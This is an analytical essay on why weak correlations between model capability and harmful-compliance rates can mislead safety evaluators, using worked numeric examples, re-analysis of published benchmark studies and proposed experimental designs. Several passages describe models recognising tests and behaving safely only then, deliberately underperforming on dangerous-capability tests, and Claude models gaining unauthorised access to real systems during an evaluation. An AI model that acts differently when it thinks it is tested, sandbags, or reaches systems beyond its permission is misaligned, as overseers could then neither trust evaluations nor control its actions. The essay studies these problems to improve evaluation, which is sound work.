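This case matches the first of the three second prompt sets above. Suppose each unit of training removes 2 points when the model thinks a request is a test and 1 point when it doesn't, and capability has the same direct effect in both settings. The developer then measures a harmful compliance rate of 2% for every model, while the rate in deployment rises from 8% to 16%.

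More capable models may also be better at recognizing tests. Suppose that training works equally well in both settings, but better recognition lowers R on D by 1 point per unit of capability. On D, R = 10 + 3C − 2T, so the developer stops at T = 4 + 1.5C. In deployment, R′ = 10 + 4C − 2T, so the five models have rates of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%. The developer described earlier who underestimated the effect of capability by a quarter used the same amounts of training but could see the rates rising on D, whereas here the rise appears only after release.

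Larger benchmarks may not fix this. Kaur points out that if a model decides how to behave once it infers that it is being tested, all its answers depend on that one decision, which limits how much any number of prompts can reveal.

A safety test can become much less informative when models recognise it. Suppose a testing procedure draws harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If unsafe models recognise the test half the time and then act like safe ones, the procedure draws harmful behaviour from only 50% of them, and a clean result is 1.8 times as likely from a safe model. A developer who had checked the procedure on a model that didn't recognise tests would still believe it was nine times as likely.

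Ulurmak and Kurban argue that claims about test recognition should state their conditions, denominators and scoring rules. The robot experiments weren't designed to measure test recognition, but Sun and colleagues expect that it would have raised refusals. If so, the already low refusal rates in those experiments would overstate how often the same models refuse outside a test.

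## What a null association in safety evaluations supports, and how to test it

Researchers have used weak correlations with capability to sort safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which benchmarks a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model. The title is the paper's term for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

The researchers measured capability with 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models. This sum, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models, served as each model's capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order in which two measures rank the models, between the capability score and each safety benchmark.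 They called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, but tests of harmful compliance did not. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means more capable models complied more often or, in the last row, knew more.

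| Test | 27 base models | 26 chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful requests | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another model | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found by automated search | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Ren and colleagues interpret a low correlation between capability and scores on a safety benchmark as a sign that the benchmark measures something distinct from capability. This inference relies on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel each other out. That assumption fails when developers train models to a fixed refusal rate on the benchmark.

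They do warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. They also recognise that training can change the correlations, and recommend checking them again as techniques such as refusal training enter new models. But they advise researchers to design benchmarks that don't correlate with capability, and a researcher who selected benchmarks by this criterion would tend to pick the ones that developers already train against.

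The 40% limit also suits their purpose better than ours. A developer can't present a larger model as a safer one if larger models score worse, so Ren and colleagues count even the 0.43 in the table as low. With 26 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so "low" means little more than "not clearly different from zero". The sample is even less informative because eight of the 26 models are different sizes of one model, Qwen 1.5.

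Among later studies, PropensityBench also found a correlation close to zero (0.10), but Wang and colleagues found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, the opposite of the pattern in the table. A correlation from one set of models therefore may not hold for the next. Because the studies used different tests and models, the change of sign isn't evidence that developers' training changed.

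### Base models and chat models

The base models in the table had almost no refusal training (T), and their capability correlated fairly strongly with compliance on direct requests (0.66, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8). Among the chat models, the correlation was 0.18, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Ren and colleagues say that their results generally change little with base models, but the correlation was much higher for base models than for chat models on all four tests of harmful compliance.

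We would expect this pattern if capability directly raises harmful compliance (R) and refusal training offsets part of the effect. It is the best evidence so far that a weak correlation in finished models can hide a stronger underlying one. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one for direct requests about one time in 20 if the two groups were independent samples, but they aren't, because many of the chat models are further-trained versions of the base models.

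The gap between the two correlations could also arise without any offsetting. Developers differ in how much refusal training they give. If those differences are unrelated to capability, they add variation to R and weaken its correlation with capability, even though each unit of capability still adds as much to R as before. Suppose a one-standard-deviation rise in capability adds 5 points to R in both groups. To produce the two correlations, everything else that affects R would need a standard deviation of about 6 points among base models and 27 among chat models. That increase is large but possible if some developers train hard for refusals and others hardly at all.

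Plotting R against capability in each group would help separate the two explanations. Offsetting flattens the slope, while unrelated differences between developers scatter the points around the line without changing its slope.

Weak base models may also have low compliance rates because they ramble instead of answering. In that case, part of the 0.66 comes from better answers rather than greater willingness to give them.

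### The audit of 21 models

Hasan and Biswas published a different kind of null result in May 2026. Across their 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had a correlation of −0.032 with the rate of harmful compliance (p = 0.89). They conclude that the two rates are effectively independent.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. That range includes both a moderate trade-off, in which models that refuse more harmless prompts comply less with harmful ones, and a moderate correlation in the other direction.

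The result also depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B had high rates of both errors and refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as any other model. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about −0.40, which isn't quite significant with 20 models but looks much more like a trade-off than independence.

Models from the same family behaved alike, so the 21 models amount to fewer than 21 independent cases. They include five from Qwen, three from Llama and two from DeepSeek. Counting each of these families as one case would leave 14 cases, and the same correlation would then have an interval from about −0.55 to 0.51.

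Unreliable judging can also pull a correlation towards zero. The two judges' rates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356, compared with 0.990 for unnecessary refusals. If the disagreement on harmful compliance were all random error, and both judges were equally prone to it, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.3.

Hasan and Biswas did not measure capability, so their null result isn't evidence about its effect on R. The closest comparison in their data is between models of different sizes within one generation. On OR-Bench, harmful compliance was 29.71% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 15.69% for the 32-billion one. For Qwen 2.5, it was 0.16% at 7 billion parameters and zero at 32 and 72 billion. Without knowing how much refusal training each model had, we can't attribute the larger DeepSeek model's lower compliance to capability.

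### Four conclusions and what each one needs

Suppose a study avoids these problems and tests five models, with capabilities from 1 to 5, on 500 prompts. Each model complies with 2% of the prompts, and the choice of prompts is the only source of error. The 95% interval for the effect of capability is then about ±0.4 percentage points per unit. The table shows what a researcher would have to add to this result to reach each of four conclusions.

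| Conclusion | Further assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Capability has little net effect on R on the training benchmark (D) under current training | Nothing else affects both capability and R, and the sample isn't missing models that failed a release test |
| Capability has little direct effect on R | Stronger models did not get more refusal training, or a more effective kind |
| Capability has little net effect on a second prompt set (D′) | The same amount of training offsets capability on both sets |
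| Future models will have similar rates | Whatever kept R flat will continue |

A zero correlation between capability and harmful compliance can be a poor guide to capability's net effect, as well as its direct effect, if a common cause such as the developer's budget determines both capability and refusal training. For example, if the harmful compliance rate in percent is R = 10 + 4C − 2T, and every developer has two units of refusal training (T) for each unit of capability (C), then R is 10% for every developer. But if one developer built a more capable model on the same budget, T would stay the same and R would rise by 4 percentage points for each added unit of C.

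A researcher could infer the second conclusion from the first by assuming faithfulness, but that is the assumption in dispute. Evidence about training can replace it. If all five models had the same refusal training, their equal scores are evidence that the direct effect is small, at least at that amount of training.

Which conclusion someone needs depends on the decision they are making. Someone deciding whether to release the fifth model may need only the first conclusion, together with evidence about the prompts users will send. Someone who wants to cut refusal training because "capability doesn't affect safety" needs the second. In the worked example, a developer who acted on the first conclusion alone and gave the fifth model the first model's training would get a harmful compliance rate of 18% instead of 2%.

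### Setting capability and refusal training separately

The most direct test is to train every combination of two levels of capability and two amounts of refusal training. With the same equation and a developer who aims at 6%, the four models would have these rates:

| | T = 8 | T = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = 3 | 6% | 2% |
| C = 4 | 10% | 6% |

The developer would normally build only the two models that score 6%, and comparing just those two, capability seems not to matter. Both effects are visible when all four models are compared. One more unit of capability adds 4 points in either column, and two more units of refusal training remove 4 points in either row.

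Biologists do much the same with gene knockouts. They first disable the compensating gene and then the original one, so any further change must come through the direct path. Mazaheri and colleagues model their method on these sequential knockouts. In their simulations, the method did no better than methods that used independence tests when an intervention shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise. At five standard deviations it did clearly better, provided it could intervene on at least two variables at once.

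For language models, the hardest part is deciding what counts as equal refusal training. The same 80,000 examples may teach a large model more than a small one, and developers usually change the learning rate and batch size with model size, as they did for Olmo 3. The experimenter could hold either the examples or the number of training steps fixed, and the two choices may give different direct effects. Even one additional training run can also be costly at the frontier. Smaller models are cheaper to train, but the effect may be larger or smaller in them.

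### Testing models without refusal training

Comparing models at T = 0, as Ren and colleagues did with base models, takes fewer resources. A developer could instead use helpful-only versions, which are closer to finished products because they follow instructions.

The direct effect at T = 0 can be very different from the effect in a released model. In the earlier non-linear example, where R = 8 × 2^(C − T), going from the first model to the second raises R from 16% to 32% without refusal training, and from 0.25% to 0.5% with six units of it. Capability doubles the rate in both cases, but the increase is 16 percentage points without refusal training and only 0.25 points with it. A researcher should therefore report the ratio as well as the difference, and shouldn't treat the result at T = 0 as a forecast for released models.

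Developers may also produce a helpful-only model by training refusals out of a finished one. This can make the model more likely to comply than if they had never trained it to refuse.

Testing models with fewer safeguards can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions, which is standard in such tests. Those safeguards differ from refusal training, but a model with neither has even less to stop it if the isolation fails.

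### Checkpoints

Refusal training takes time, so a researcher can look for the effect of capability before training has offset it. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* makes the general point that measurements must be faster than a system's return to equilibrium. For language models, this means saving checkpoints during refusal training and comparing models after equal amounts of it.

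In the worked example, the models with C = 3 and C = 4 both finish at 2%, after 10 and 12 units of refusal training. After four units each, their rates are 14% and 18%, which shows the 4-point direct effect. Comparing each model halfway through its own training would hide half of that effect, because the models would have had five and six units and their rates would be 12% and 14%.

Developers already test unfinished models for other purposes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for deliberate underperformance and refusals that used transcripts from two partly trained snapshots and the final model. Running a safety benchmark on such snapshots would add little to the cost.

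The main weakness of comparing checkpoints is that other things change between them besides the amount of refusal training. Developers often mix refusal examples with training on mathematics, coding and following instructions, so a later checkpoint may be more capable as well as more likely to refuse. If refusal examples were present from the start, there may be no checkpoint from before training was adjusted for capability. The comparison also requires a record of how much refusal training came before each checkpoint, which outsiders rarely have.

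### Prompts that developers haven't seen

A developer can't train a model until R reaches a target on prompts the developer has never seen. If R is flat on D but rises with capability on withheld prompts, a general lack of effect can't explain the flat result on D.

This design is the most practical one for outsiders because it needs no access to training records. But a flat result on the withheld prompts is ambiguous, because the cancellation on D may carry over to them, especially if they come from the same pool. Prompts from a different pool reduce this risk, but a rise on those prompts doesn't show the size of the direct effect on D.

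Prompts withheld from training can still look like a test, which could hide an effect of capability that appears in ordinary use. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that it considers its methods for measuring this imperfect.

Keeping test prompts secret also becomes less effective over time. Once an evaluator tells developers how their models did, the developers can train on similar prompts, and the next round of results will reflect that training.

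### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test keeps a researcher from mistaking a weak study's non-significant result for evidence of no effect. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out every effect at least that large. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect must lie inside the chosen limits.

For the five models that scored 2%, that interval is about ±0.33 points per unit of capability. The result would pass with limits of ±0.5 and fail with limits of ±0.25, so the researcher must set the limits before seeing the data.

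This test gives mixed results on the published correlations when the limits are ±0.40. The chat models' correlation of 0.18 on direct requests fails because its 90% interval reaches 0.48. Even if the true correlation were zero, a study would need about 51 models to have an 80% chance of passing. The correlation between the two kinds of error in the 21-model audit just passes, since the lower end of its interval is −0.397, but it fails without Airavata-7B.

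An equivalence test shows only that the net effect is small. If training against the benchmark exactly cancelled the effect of capability, the data would easily pass the test, and a larger sample would make the result more convincing.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on which the researcher already expects an effect. If that effect doesn't appear with the same models and methods, a null result on another test means little. The last row of the table from *Safetywashing* can serve as a positive control. It covers WMDP, a set of questions that tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and more capable models should clearly score higher on it.

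The correlation was 0.91 among base models and 0.89 among chat models, so the chat models' capability scores were reliable enough for a strong relationship to show. Poor measurement of capability is therefore unlikely to explain why the correlation for direct requests fell from 0.66 to 0.18.

The control also supports the earlier point that a stronger model can give more dangerous answers at the same compliance rate, since the stronger chat models had far more knowledge that could be useful for weapons.

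However, a correlation of 0.89 is easy to find, and finding it doesn't show that a study could find one of 0.3. A better control would be to make a version of one of the models with less refusal training and check that the benchmark registers the difference. In the worked example, removing two units of that training should raise R from 2% to 6%, and 500 prompts would normally be enough to detect the increase.

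The first control shows that the study can measure capability, and the second shows that it can measure a change in R, but neither can detect cancellation. Deliberate underperformance could also make the first control unreliable. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks models could lower their scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on instruction or by their own choice. The strongest models' scores would then understate their knowledge.

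### When no experiment is possible

An outside researcher may have records of capability, refusal training and compliance but no way to train models. Choosing the right calculation is then difficult because it depends on how the developer decided when to stop training.

Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests*, offer a partial solution. They wanted to test whether smoking affects blood glucose, using data on 3,477 people. They had three candidate sets of assumptions, each of which leads to a different estimate of the effect:

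- The recorded background variables, such as age and weight, account for every common cause of smoking and glucose.
- Smoking affects glucose only through high blood pressure.
- Past high blood pressure affects glucose only through smoking.

The data can't confirm that any of the sets is correct. But if smoking has no effect and at least one set is correct, then at least one of the three estimates should be zero apart from sampling error, and so should their product. Yang and colleagues therefore reject the hypothesis of no effect only when the product is clearly different from zero, which doesn't require knowing which set is correct.

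The same idea works for refusal training. Fitting R to C and T is right if the developer sets training in advance, and fitting T to C and R is right if the developer adjusts training in response to feedback. If both estimates are clearly above zero, the researcher can conclude that capability has a direct effect without knowing which rule the developer used.

A failure to reject is much less informative than a rejection. When a developer follows feedback closely, the first estimate is near zero even though the effect is large, so the product is small. The test also requires at least one of the two calculations to be right, and neither fits a developer who plans an amount of training and then corrects only part of the error.

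### Why the source of a reassuring result matters for forecasts

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed a reassuring conclusion of this sort, Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, which is a different problem from complying with a user's harmful request. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

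Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions.

If risk is low because models have limited capability, a finding of low risk becomes less reassuring as models improve. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

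How long such reassurance lasts depends on how fast capabilities advance. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A dangerous capability that was 12 months away at the old pace would be six months away at double the pace, or four to nine months away across the interval. This smooth projection could also be wrong because capabilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations.

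Harmful compliance rates raise the same problem. The five models in the worked example could all score 2% for several reasons, which lead to different forecasts for the next two:

| Why the first five models scored 2% | Sixth model | Seventh model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability has no direct effect | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal training offsets the effect and keeps doing so | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal training offsets the effect but stops working after 14 units | 6% | 10% |
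| The models are too weak to give harmful answers to most prompts | 2% until they are strong enough, then higher | 2% until they are strong enough, then higher |

The published scores are identical in all four cases until a model misses the target. A developer could get an earlier warning of the third case if its own training records showed each additional unit of refusal training starting to lower R by less than the one before. To test for the fourth case, it could run helpful-only versions of its models and have experts judge whether the answers would work.
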